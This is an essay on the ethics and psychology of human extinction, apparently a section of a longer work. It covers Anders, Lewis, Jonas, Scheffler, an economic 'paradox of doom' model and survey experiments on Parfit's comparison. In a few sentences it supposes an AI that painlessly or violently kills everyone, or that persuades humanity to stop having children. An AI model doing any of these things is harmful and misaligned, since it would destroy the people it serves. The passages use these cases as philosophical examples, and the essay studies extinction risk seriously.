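Anders is asking people to feel visceral fear out of impersonal concern, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If people feel less for a hundred victims than for one, and nothing for a whole city, fear for everybody should be the hardest for them to feel. His position also changes between the two texts. In 1956 the fear that matches the danger is one that should paralyse us, which would keep us from protesting. By 1959 he is asking for a fear that moves people to act, so he has chosen it at least partly because it is useful. That may be a sound choice, but it means the fear he recommends is no longer simply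 the one that fits the danger.

*Commandments in the Atomic Age*, which Anders published in a German newspaper in 1957, begins by telling the reader that her first thought on waking should be "Atom". *Reflections* describes "spiritual exercises" that a person must try again and again, though they usually fail. She tries to feel the danger and can't. The futility of the attempt then overwhelms her, and she may mistake that feeling for fear of the bomb. She soon gives up, embarrassed or perhaps relieved, and goes back to feelings on an ordinary scale. Anders calls this retreat pleasant but suicidal.

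A natural objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Anders admits that people's emotional capacity may be fixed, but he says that a moralist would still have to demand that they exceed it, and that only repeated attempts could show whether they can. Fritz also accepts standards of fitting emotion that nobody can meet, but this is a weaker claim, because people can fall short of a standard without being to blame. Anders speaks of a duty, and it seems unfair to condemn people for having an ordinary human capacity for emotion.

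A duty to *try* to be afraid is much easier to defend, and Anders comes close to saying that this is all he means. He says in the *Theses* that repeated failure does not refute the need to keep trying. He also thinks the failures are useful, because people can take each one as a warning against starting anything whose effects exceed their capacity to fear. This may be the most practical idea in his work on the bomb, and it doesn't require anyone to become more afraid. A woman who tries and fails to feel the deaths of eight billion people has learned that her feelings will not stop her from contributing to them. She would do better to rely on other safeguards, such as a rule she has agreed to in advance or a colleague with the authority to say no.

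### Lewis and the game of darts

C. S. Lewis, the novelist, literary scholar and Christian apologist, gave nearly the opposite advice in *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), written before the hydrogen bomb existed. Readers were asking how to live with the atomic bomb, and he told them to live as they would have when plague visited London almost every year, or when Vikings might land and cut their throats any night. Scientists had added one more chance of early and painful death to a world already full of them, where everybody was going to die anyway. If a bomb was coming, people should spend the time praying, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep". Bombs might break people's bodies, he wrote, but they "need not dominate our minds".

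Lewis's argument about individual death depends on how much the risk of extinction adds to a person's chance of dying. A healthy woman of 35 in a rich country has roughly a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. If she gives extinction within the decade a probability of 0.1%, her total rises to about 1.1%, and Lewis is right that very little has changed for her. If she gives it 10%, the total is nearly 11%. It would be odd to dismiss that increase by telling her that she was already going to die, since that is also true of cancer patients and we still treat them. Still, Lewis is giving advice about how to behave, and it might be good advice at 11% too, because she would still have children to bathe.

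Lewis saw that none of this applies to extinction. Immediately after the passage about darts, he has the reader reply that she is worried about the bomb destroying civilisation altogether, so that "the lights may be put out for ever", rather than about dying, which is nothing new. He says this is much nearer the real point, and starts a separate argument to deal with it.

People who share the essay often leave out that argument. Someone who reposted it online for readers worried about AI recommended the first three paragraphs, which end just before the question of extinction comes up, and disowned the supernaturalism towards the end. Smethurst, an editor at the Christian organisation The Gospel Coalition, quotes the same famous lines and stops at the same place. The part that circulates therefore addresses personal concern, but readers may easily think it also addresses the fear that humanity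 will end.

Lewis also argues that humanity was always going to end. The sun and the other stars will run down, and no life will be left anywhere to remember that life existed. Even if civilisation lasted for billions of years, that would be so short compared with the lifeless time before and after it that he cannot feel excited about its being cut shorter. He compares nature to a sinking ship. He concedes that passengers who hear that the boiler may blow up now will not be indifferent, but he argues that those who knew the ship was sinking will be less desperate than those who imagined it might arrive somewhere.

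One reader of the repost objected that it matters greatly whether humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. The objection seems right. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and the Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion, so extinction now would come after about 0.03% of the time available. Comparing a span of life with the lifeless time before and after it would also imply that the forty years a murder victim loses are nothing, a conclusion Lewis would surely have rejected.

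His argument does weaken part of Anders's case, however. Much of what Anders finds terrible about extinction is its effect on the past. In *Reflections* he writes that people used to die within a larger human world, which could remember them, and that if mankind perished the dead would die a second time. No struggle, love or comfort would have existed, and it would all have been in vain. But if being forgotten by everyone makes a life vain, the burning out of the stars will make it vain just as surely, and getting rid of every bomb on Earth would only postpone this. Anders has a stronger argument when he calls later generations "neighbours in time", whose houses will burn if we set fire to our own, because an early extinction would deprive them of something that a late one would not.

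Lewis mainly wants to establish that nature isn't all there is. If it were, he thinks, people could kill themselves, take what pleasure they could, or defy the universe by living according to human values, even though the universe is bound to win. He calls defiance incomparably better than pleasure-seeking, and more likely to preserve civilisation, but considers it incoherent because the values would themselves be products of blind forces. A reader who doubts that this makes defiance incoherent, and thinks kindness is worth something wherever it came from, has no reason to share Lewis's indifference to how long humanity lasts.

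Another claim in Lewis's essay doesn't depend on its theology or astronomy. He says that people must never put survival first, "not even the survival of our species", and that survival isn't worth having unless they can get it by honourable and merciful means. Anders's rejection of pacifism shows why someone might make this claim. In a 1986 self-interview quoted in The Brooklyn Rail, he says that the task is to end the danger "by putting the annihilators in danger". A person who is frightened enough for humanity can justify almost anything in this way, since almost anything is less bad than extinction. Fear may therefore be entirely appropriate to the danger and still be a poor guide to which responses are permissible.

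### Jonas and the uses of imagined loss

Hans Jonas, who like Anders had studied under Martin Heidegger, tried to give fear a more definite role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had extended the effects of human action so far into the future that ethics needed a new principle: people must act so that genuine human life on Earth can continue. To apply it, they would need what he called a *heuristics of fear*, a method of finding things out through fear.

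Jonas thinks that people recognise evils more easily than goods. They rarely think about the value of health until they fall ill, or of honesty until somebody lies to them. So someone who wants to know what she values about humanity should imagine losing it and notice what she recoils from. A world without human beings might horrify her, but so might one in which people lived on in comfort with nothing left to decide, and that would show her that she cares about more than humanity's survival.

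People don't feel such fear automatically. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, had built his politics on the fear of violent death, which nobody needs to practise. Jonas points out that the fate of people not yet born doesn't frighten us in the same way. He therefore describes two duties, to form an idea of the distant effects of technology and to summon up a feeling appropriate to that idea. Anders asks for something similar, but the feeling Jonas describes is milder. For Jonas it is an attitude that a person deliberately adopts, and it need not be a fear she feels physically.

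Jonas's best-known rule is a separate claim that when forecasts of a technology's effects conflict and the stakes are this high, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argues that long-range forecasts are too uncertain for anyone to settle the matter by calculation. Evolution can tolerate mistakes because its steps are small, while technology takes enormous steps and may leave no time to correct errors. Technological projects also gather momentum, so people who freely begin one may be unable to stop it. Above all, he thinks nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, however good the odds.

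Jonas's rule gives different answers from a calculation of expected lives. Suppose a technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save 100 million people. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, the expected deaths are 80 million and the expected number saved is 99 million, so the calculation narrowly favours going ahead, whereas Jonas's rule forbids it. The calculation would also oppose going ahead if it included future generations.

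A person could apply this rule with a checklist and feel nothing. A person can also use fear to discover how much humanity's survival matters to her, then put that value into an ordinary calculation and ignore the rule. The claim about imagined loss concerns what is valuable, and the claim about forecasts concerns what to do when one doesn't know what will happen, but neither is evidence of how probable a disaster is.

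Distinguishing between using fear to discover what we value and using it to decide what to forbid helps answer the complaint that people can fear any disaster they can imagine. Someone who terrifies herself with the thought that a new vaccine will make the whole human race infertile will learn that she wants there to be future generations, which is perhaps worth knowing, but she will learn nothing about the vaccine. Jonas held that a bare possibility is enough for discovering what we value. It can't be enough for deciding what to forbid, because every technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and a rule that prohibited technologies on that basis would prohibit all of them. The rule needs some test of which bad forecasts are credible, and fear can't supply it, since the vaccine story may be as frightening as a well-supported one.

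The other difficulty is that caution has dangers of its own. Anders reports a political version of this objection in the *Theses*: the philosopher Karl Jaspers and others held that only the threat of total annihilation kept totalitarianism in check. On this view, giving up the bomb also risked a terrible outcome. Anders replied that political situations change, and that an atomic war would rule out all further change. He also thought that threatening everyone with annihilation was itself totalitarian.

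Jonas has a similar reply. One can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so he would allow a people to stake everything to escape the worst, though never merely to improve their condition. This deals well with promises of abundance. If AI would make everyone rich, people can wait a few more years to be rich. It deals less well with someone who claims that humanity will succumb to an engineered plague or a nuclear war *without* advanced AI to protect it. Then both courses have extinction as their bad forecast, and a rule that says to heed the bad forecast doesn't choose between them. People have to compare how likely each is, which is the calculation Jonas thought too uncertain to rely on. (Whether governments should regulate on the basis of public fear is a further dispute.)

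### Advice for someone who believes and is calm

Anders would tell the woman with a credence of 10% that her calm reflects her own psychology and isn't evidence about AI. He would ask when she last tried to imagine the extinction she believes is possible. If she has tried and failed, he would tell her to try again and to be careful what she helps to build in the meantime. If she has never tried, he has a real complaint against her, and she can't answer it by saying that people are bad at imagining large numbers.

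Lewis would probably approve of her holidays and her pension, as long as she was also doing her duty. She can take this as permission not to think about extinction all day, which is worth having. Anders refuses to give that permission, since he wants "Atom" to be people's first thought on waking. But Lewis's view gives her no reason to think that extinction would be no great loss, unless she agrees with him that a longer human future would make hardly any difference.

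Jonas sets her a test she could pass. He would ask whether she can say what would be lost, in enough detail for it to matter to her, and whether she gives enough weight to the bad forecast when she decides what to work on and what to refuse. If she can do both, she has done most of what he asks, even if she sleeps soundly. But someone who talks fluently about extinction and cannot name anything in particular she would be sorry to lose has little understanding of the event she is assigning a probability to.

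## Two imagined endings of the world and what they show about personal concern

When people say what they would be sorry to lose in extinction, they usually name things in the future. In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that they would also lose their present sense that their own activities are worth doing. Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gave *The Afterlife* as two lectures at Berkeley and published them with a third lecture and replies by four other philosophers as *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death, which almost everyone takes for granted.

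Scheffler first imagines a woman who knows that she will live out a normal lifespan, and that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. The collision won't shorten her life, and she won't experience it. Scheffler still expects that she would be dismayed immediately, without first weighing the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and genocide. He infers that people value things other than their own experiences, and that they want what they value to last, whether or not its survival would produce the best total outcome.

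The news would also change what she does. If she works on a cure for cancer, success may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients for only a few decades. Many people would have less reason to build railways, reform institutions or write for posterity, and would probably be less keen to have children. Yet cancer researchers work cheerfully on cures they don't expect to live to see, so it is the deaths of everyone else, rather than their own, that would make the work seem pointless.

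One could reply that this is just good sense about goals nobody can reach. Scheffler agrees that pursuing an impossible goal makes no sense, but he is struck by how many people pursue goals that will be reached, if at all, only after they die.

### What infertility removes from the story

The asteroid also kills everyone the woman loves who is still alive a month after her death. That would horrify her even if the rest of humanity survived, so her horror doesn't show that she cares about humanity. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which people have become infertile and there have been no recorded births for more than 25 years. Humanity is dying out, but everyone can live a full life.

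In this scenario, the end of humanity doesn't cut anyone's life short. The woman's friends will live as long as they would have anyway, and nobody will be born after them, so she has no identifiable victim to grieve over. Scheffler admits that some of her particular attachments are still affected, because her nation and its traditions will end sooner than she had hoped. But if she still finds the prospect terrible, her concern for the survival of her loved ones can't be the reason.

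In the novel, most people become apathetic. They lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive it. The main character, an Oxford don, tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but seldom succeeds. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details. His *afterlife conjecture* is that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went. He allows that people would still want relief from severe pain, that friendship would probably still matter, and that playing Monopoly would be no more pointless than before.

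The conjecture is easier to believe about cancer research than about a good dinner. Scheffler suggests that people think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations, so even private pleasures may depend on that chain continuing. He grants that reactions here would vary a lot between people.

Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead in the not too distant future, and that nobody treats this as a global emergency. In the infertile world, the same people die on the same dates, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them. Yet people would regard this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in certain respects, it matters more to people that strangers come into existence than that they themselves and their loved ones survive.

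Scheffler considers the objection that people would merely be shocked because they had expected humanity to continue, just as someone who grew up believing she was immortal would be shocked to learn the truth at forty. He doubts that a generation raised to know it was the last would be any more confident in the value of what it did. Another objection is that the last people alive would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler imagines robots that would keep them comfortable, and finds it incredible that this would reconcile them to the end of humanity. Both answers rest on his sense of what is plausible, and neither can be tested by experiment.

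The paper *Valuing the "afterlife"* argues that his comparison is fallacious, and it certainly has a gap. Losing one kidney is usually not a disaster and losing the second is, but it doesn't follow that the second was always worth more than the first. Similarly, people may be able to bear the deaths of everyone now alive only because others will replace them. To find out how much the replacements matter in themselves, one would have to imagine a world in which nobody is born and nobody dies. Many people would find that strange but might not call it a catastrophe.

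Scheffler's narrower claim, that people need others to come after them for their projects to keep their point because they are in fact going to die, survives this objection. On this claim, people depend on later generations as a person with only one kidney depends on that kidney.

### A personal loss that depends on strangers

If Scheffler is right, concern for oneself and for particular people is less separate from concern for humanity than it has so far looked. A woman of seventy who thinks extinction might come by the end of the century has more at stake than her remaining years. She may have spent thirty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language. If nobody will be alive to use it, her work has achieved much less than she thought, which is a setback in her own life even if she dies peacefully before the extinction.

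Her distress is personal in the sense that it concerns what her life amounts to, but it is about whether people she will never meet are going to exist. Ordinary selfishness wouldn't relieve it, since looking after her health and savings wouldn't bring the dictionary any readers. Scheffler says that people overestimate how self-sufficient they are, and that we usually think of future generations as depending on us without noticing that we depend on them. He doesn't regard her distress as hidden altruism.

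Scheffler tests the point by imagining that an all-powerful being offers the people of the infertile world either a real human future or a drug that would make them falsely believe in one. Either would restore their enthusiasm, but they would not regard the two as equally good. So people seem to think that the worth of what they do depends on humanity actually surviving, not just on their believing it will. Scheffler allows that they might be wrong. He is unsure, for instance, whether a historian would be making a mistake by giving up a study of Bulgarian military history after hearing that humanity would soon end.

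This gives the calm person a reason to fear extinction beyond her expected loss of years. But the strength of that reason is easy to exaggerate, because extinction is certain in both of Scheffler's stories, whereas she gives it a one in ten chance. If a project would be worthless without a human future, a 10% chance of losing that future lowers the project's expected value by about a tenth, and few people abandon a project for that. The apathy in the novel resembles the despair that Blatter thought might suit a harm that is bound to happen. At 10%, the imagined endings are more useful for finding out what one values, as Jonas recommended, than as a guide to how one should feel.

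Caring about something in the sense of depending on it is also different from being willing to make sacrifices for it. Scheffler offers a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives, and living longer as the only human being left on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, but he admits that this is largely because a solitary life would seem worthless to him. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a better test, which Scheffler gives in a footnote. In Kolodny's version, the person who chooses the longer life reaches a ripe old age in company, and humanity perishes when she does. Someone who still prefers to die sooner can't be doing so to avoid loneliness. (She may be doing so to save her children, since they would perish too. To exclude that motive as well, her longer life would have to cost humanity its fertility and kill nobody.)

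### Why an early end should trouble anyone

Humanity will die out eventually, and hardly anyone is demoralised by this. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. A doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler thinks that the scene is funny because the end is so remote, and that the boy might have a point if it were due shortly after his own natural death.

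Susan Wolf draws the opposite lesson in her reply, according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She agrees that news of approaching extinction would disorient people at first, but she sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping one another. Alvy would have plenty of time to put his homework to use even if the world had only eighty years left.

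Wolf asks how people ought to react, while Scheffler mostly predicts how they would. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) takes up her question too, and Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, suggests that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's endings. How much would survive depends on the activity. A scientist who closes her cancer laboratory in the infertile world is reacting reasonably, because her work has lost most of its purpose, but she could retrain in palliative care, which would be in great demand. Someone who stops reading novels because there will be no readers in two hundred years seems to be making a mistake, unless she had been reading them for the sake of future generations.

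Scheffler isn't sure that people have a reason to react differently to humanity ending soon and ending eventually. He speculates that nobody knows how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters. That explanation doesn't help him much, because if people stay calm about the distant end only because they can't grasp it, someone who did grasp it might conclude that everything was already pointless, or might agree with Wolf that even an early end needn't make anything pointless.

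A better explanation is that most of the things people work towards need humanity to last a few more generations, but not forever. Suppose researchers find a cure for a cancer in 2060. If humanity lasts another thousand years, the cure will help patients throughout that time, and nobody would think the research a waste because it won't help patients for a billion years. If humanity ends in 2061, the cure will help hardly anyone. This explains why an early end is worse than a late one for work on the dictionary and in the laboratory, but it doesn't explain why an early end would make dinner less enjoyable.

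Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the thought that extinction soon would be unfortunate because humanity still has important work to do. Extinction after that work was finished would not be regrettable in the same way. He contrasts this with the view that early extinction is bad because it would prevent so much happiness. James Lenman, whom Scheffler cites, thinks the timing of humanity's end makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint, but that each generation has good reasons of its own to prefer a later end.

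Trisel (2004) describes the argument that people want to leave a trace of themselves, such as a painting, and want someone to be around to appreciate it. Lewis's point about the stars implies that no trace will last forever, but someone content with a few centuries still has something to lose from an early extinction.

### Selfish genes and the practice of valuing

Harry Frankfurt questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as it looks. According to the Notre Dame review, he thinks it may signify little more than that natural selection has given people such desires. Scheffler anticipated a similar point about the desire for descendants in his lectures, where he says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love wouldn't show that it isn't really love. That seems a sufficient answer if Frankfurt means that the concern isn't genuine. It is a weaker answer to the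 suspicion that nothing justifies the concern, because natural selection would have produced the desire whether or not humanity's survival was worth caring about. But the same is true of the fear of one's own death, and few people give up that fear when they learn that it evolved.

Seana Shiffrin largely accepts the afterlife conjecture but disagrees about what people would be dismayed to lose. According to a blogger's reading notes on her reply, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks the loss of the human practice of valuing would dismay people more than the destruction of valuable projects. The title of her reply presents a choice between preserving the valued and preserving valuing.

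This affects what would count as consolation. If machines perfectly preserved every painting, score and dictionary after the last human died, someone who cared only about the valued things should be fairly content. On Shiffrin's view, what mattered most would be lost, because nobody would be left to find the paintings beautiful. Scheffler considers in a footnote whether a new species of non-human persons could replace humanity. He thinks they might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but he doubts that people would regard them as just as good.

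### Nobody left to suffer the loss

If Epicurus was right, this dismay is misplaced. He held that death is nothing to the person who dies, because while she exists she isn't dead, and once she is dead she no longer exists to suffer. The argument fits extinction even better than an ordinary death. When one person dies, her family grieves, but if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve or to regret the unfinished dictionary. An Epicurean could accept that it is reasonable to fear a painful end but deny that humanity's absence afterward is anything to fear.

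Scheffler's reaction to the woman who shrugs at the asteroid offers a partial answer. If she is distressed about what will happen after her death, she must care about more than her own experiences. This shows that most people aren't Epicureans, but it doesn't show that they are right to care about more than their own experiences.

The usual reply, which Thomas Nagel and Fred Feldman have defended, is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. Somebody who dies at forty but would have lived happily to eighty has lost forty years. She never experiences that loss, but people can be worse off without knowing it, as when a letter offering someone her ideal job goes missing in the post. On this view, an AI that painlessly killed eight billion people who would otherwise have lived another forty years on average would deprive them of 320 billion years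 of life. An Epicurean would object that the person who never gets the letter is at least alive to be harmed, and some philosophers still find that persuasive. But anyone who thinks it a misfortune to die in one's sleep at twenty has already rejected the Epicurean view.

The deprivation reply doesn't cover the infertile world, however, because nobody there loses any years. The people who are never born can't be deprived of anything, since they don't exist. So if it is bad that humanity ends in this way, either it is bad for the people already alive, whose activities lose their point, or it is bad without being bad for any particular person. Scheffler emphasises the former. (Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone, on which psychologists have based experiments, concerns the latter.)

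Kolodny's reply complicates the idea of deprivation. In his third lecture, Scheffler argues that fearing death is reasonable but that immortality would be no solution, because love, achievement and the other things people cherish get their value from their place in a limited life. Reading notes by the same blogger, *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), say that Kolodny separates the fear of missing future goods from the fear of being extinguished. If endless life would have no value, it is unclear what good alternative a person who fears being extinguished has in mind, and Kolodny argues that this fear can't be self-interested in the way that the fear of missing future goods is.

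The same distinction applies to humanity. Someone may be afraid that humanity will miss a splendid future, or simply that it will cease to exist. A pessimist who expects the coming centuries to be mostly miserable has no reason for the first fear, but she could still have the second.

### From needing future people to loving humanity

Some readers took *Death and the Afterlife* to mean that people should protect future generations because their own lives would feel empty otherwise. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler rejects that reading and turns his earlier predictions into an account of the reasons people have to care about humanity's survival. People have an interest in that survival because many of their activities depend on it. They also love humanity, and they value things such as singing, jokes and kindness that would disappear with it. He also thinks there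 is a kind of reciprocity between generations, since future people need us to exist and we need them for our lives to have their full value.

Scheffler says that future generations do not matter to people *solely* because people have an interest in their survival. People have that interest partly because future generations already matter to them. This answers the charge of selfishness, but it makes the interest less important as a separate reason. Greaves develops this objection in her review of his book, both titled *Why Worry About Future Generations?* If the reason really is self-interested, she finds it somewhat grotesque, because it means protecting quadrillions of possible people so that one can feel better about one's life while hanging out the laundry. If it is not, she thinks it adds nothing to the claim that people love humanity, or that future people matter.

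Greaves prefers a broadly utilitarian account, on which everybody's welfare counts equally whenever they live. She calls 10 quadrillion future people a fairly conservative estimate. On that figure, raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million is about as bad as killing a tenth of the world's population. A one in five million chance of extinction means 1,600 expected deaths among people now alive, but two billion expected lives lost once future people are included. Scheffler's reasons don't get stronger as the number of future people increases. He thinks people are attached to humanity and to the things they already value, and want them to continue, which is different from wanting as many happy people as possible to exist.

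Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, suggest that love of humanity may be the basic reason, with the others resting on it. They also wonder how much these reasons weigh. By comparison, people in rich countries may have reasons to end global poverty that come from the structure of their own values, but those reasons would be trivial next to the badness of poverty itself. They do think Scheffler's approach has the advantage that it can be used before philosophers agree on how to count people who may never exist. They add that if justice requires us to protect other people's chances of leading worthwhile lives, and those lives depend on a human future, then we may owe it to people *now alive* not to risk extinction.

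Love of humanity is hard to classify as either personal or impersonal concern. Like love for a person, it is an attachment to something that already exists and that one would grieve to lose, but most of the people humanity will eventually include are strangers. Someone could feel this love strongly and have no opinion about whether a larger population would be better. Someone could also lack it without being selfish. Greaves doubts that it is healthy to need future people in order to find one's own life worthwhile, and says that mindfulness would encourage people to appreciate the present instead. That is good advice for someone who can't enjoy daily life because humanity may end, but it is incomplete for someone who might help prevent that end.

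### Why believing in the danger might weaken prevention

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) study how a risk of extinction affects people's willingness to wait for benefits. They reach a conclusion like Scheffler's, but with a very different approach.

The model has two dangers in each period, which can be taken as a year. Humanity dies out with probability *M*. If it doesn't, any given person still dies with probability *m*. A purely selfish person doesn't care which danger kills her. She survives the year with probability (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), so a pleasure next year is worth that fraction of the same pleasure now, assuming she has no other reason to prefer it sooner. Economists call this fraction a discount factor, and the lower it is, the more impatient the person is.

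Now suppose that she cares about her descendants' pleasures as much as her own. If the birth rate is *b*, her family line grows or shrinks each year by a factor of (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*), and her discount factor becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). When births replace deaths, (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals one, which leaves 1 − *M*. Her own mortality no longer gives her a reason to hurry, because if she dies a descendant will enjoy the benefit in her place. But *M* remains, because having more members protects a family against the loss of one but not against an event that kills them all.

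Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so replacing each person who dies with one child offsets only part of the loss. They represent this with an exponent, *α*, between zero and one. The table shows how much a benefit thirty years away is worth to each decision-maker if *m* is 1% and the gene's *α* is one half. An extinction risk of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over a decade.

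| Whose benefit counts | Discount factor | Value with no extinction risk | Value with 1% extinction risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish person | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| A gene, in a constant population | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)^(1 − *α*) | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| A family line of constant size | 1 − *M* | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The extinction risk reduces the value in every row by about 26%, so caring about one's descendants does not lessen the loss. These calculations use the risk people believe in. Someone who has never heard of the danger plans as if *M* were zero, and becomes less patient when she comes to believe in it.

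Preventing extinction usually requires sacrifices now for benefits later, and people who have just recognised the danger give less weight to the future. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, paradoxically, acknowledging the risk may make people less willing to invest in reducing it, which would make extinction more likely still. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, because people can approve such a measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

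That exception is a large one, since nobody proposes a safety measure without claiming that it will reduce the danger. The model also treats *M* as fixed and doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on lowering it, so the equations don't prove the paradox, which is an inference from people's impatience. Still, the paradox contains a sound idea, which is that the same reduction in risk adds less time when the remaining danger is greater. If extinction has a 2% chance of happening each year, humanity can expect to last about 50 years, and cutting the risk to 1% adds another 50. If the risk is 6%, cutting it to 5% adds only about three. Somebody who thinks that nuclear war or an engineered plague will probably wipe out humanity soon therefore has less to gain from making AI safe.

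Growiec and Prettner, like Scheffler, expect the prospect of extinction to weaken people's interest in long-term work, but they give different reasons. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people enjoy things as much as ever but want them sooner, so they save less and spend more on holidays when told that the end may be near. The people in James's novel can't enjoy even the holidays. If people facing extinction ate out more, that would therefore support the economists' explanation, and if they ate out less, it would support Scheffler's, though he says that comfort and pleasure would probably suffer least.

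The model and Scheffler's stories also differ over certainty. In the model, an extinction whose date everybody knows has no effect on an individual's impatience in the years before it, because she becomes impatient only when she doesn't know whether she will be alive to receive a later benefit. In Scheffler's stories the end is certain, and that certainty is what demoralises people. So the model doesn't support his prediction about a world that knows it is doomed. It applies more directly to the woman who thinks there is a one in ten chance, and it predicts only that she should be a little less keen to save for her pension.

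Scheffler is more hopeful about prevention. He thinks that if people recognised how much they depend on future generations, they might be more determined to protect them, and he considers it fortunate that people have some control over humanity's survival, unlike their own survival after death. This is compatible with apathy in the infertile world, where nobody thinks anything can be done. Growiec and Prettner's exception also depends on whether people think anything can be done. Neither the lectures nor the model tests whether people behave this way, but both imply that a campaigner who convinces the public that extinction is likely, and leaves them thinking it can't be prevented, may get less help than if she had said nothing.

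## Experiments on extinction and large numbers of deaths

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, thought that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of everyone who could have lived later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. According to Schubert's blog post *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, and he predicted that most people would disagree. His reason, according to *The Psychologist*, was that even a tiny fraction of humanity could carry civilisation on for millions of years.

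With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the first war and the second. But the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of a hundred years. Someone who also counts those people, and who expects the survivors of the first war to recover, will think the second difference is more than 60,000 times as large as the first.

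### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who disagree about Parfit's comparison usually disagree about whether extinction is bad apart from the way it happens. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death that going extinct involves. If an AI killed everyone violently, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, but only because no catastrophe could have more victims. If an AI instead gave people honest and persuasive arguments against having children, and humanity died out over the next 120 years, nothing bad would necessarily have happened.

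On *further-loss views*, it is also bad that nobody exists afterwards. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with celibacy in general but thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children. Supporters disagree about what the further loss is. Many point to the happiness of future people, others to unfinished work, art, or the existence of beings who can tell right from wrong. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) argues that views that add other values to the welfare of future people run into conflicts they can't plausibly resolve, so it is better to count welfare alone.

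A small group of people think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring this about.

Someone with an equivalence view can still be terrified of AI, because eight billion violent deaths are frightening in themselves. She can also expect people who know what is happening to suffer more than in other catastrophes, because they couldn't console one another with the thought that life will go on. If the deaths were instantaneous and painless, her view of them would depend on whether she agrees with Epicurus that death isn't bad for the person who dies.

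Further-loss views also depend on who counts as human. Some philosophers use "humanity" to include any descendants with a comparable moral status, even machines. If an AI with that status killed every member of our species and then flourished, these philosophers might call this a horrible mass killing but not human extinction. So someone can agree that human extinction must be prevented and still be willing to see machines replace our species.

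### Parfit's prediction tested

In the article that the blog post summarises, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general. They found that 78% called it bad, and that participants on average felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.01 on a seven-point scale). Participants expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse.

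The researchers then put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 British people. The three outcomes were:

- There is no catastrophe.
- There is a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- There is a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make it more believable that humanity could recover, and dropped the words "peace" and "nuclear war" because these might have affected the answers. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues say that a person finds extinction *uniquely bad* if she chooses the second difference.

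Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the deaths of 80% and go on to a long future. In the fourth, they were told that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole study with 855 Americans. They also repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people from effective altruist and related groups who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

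| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
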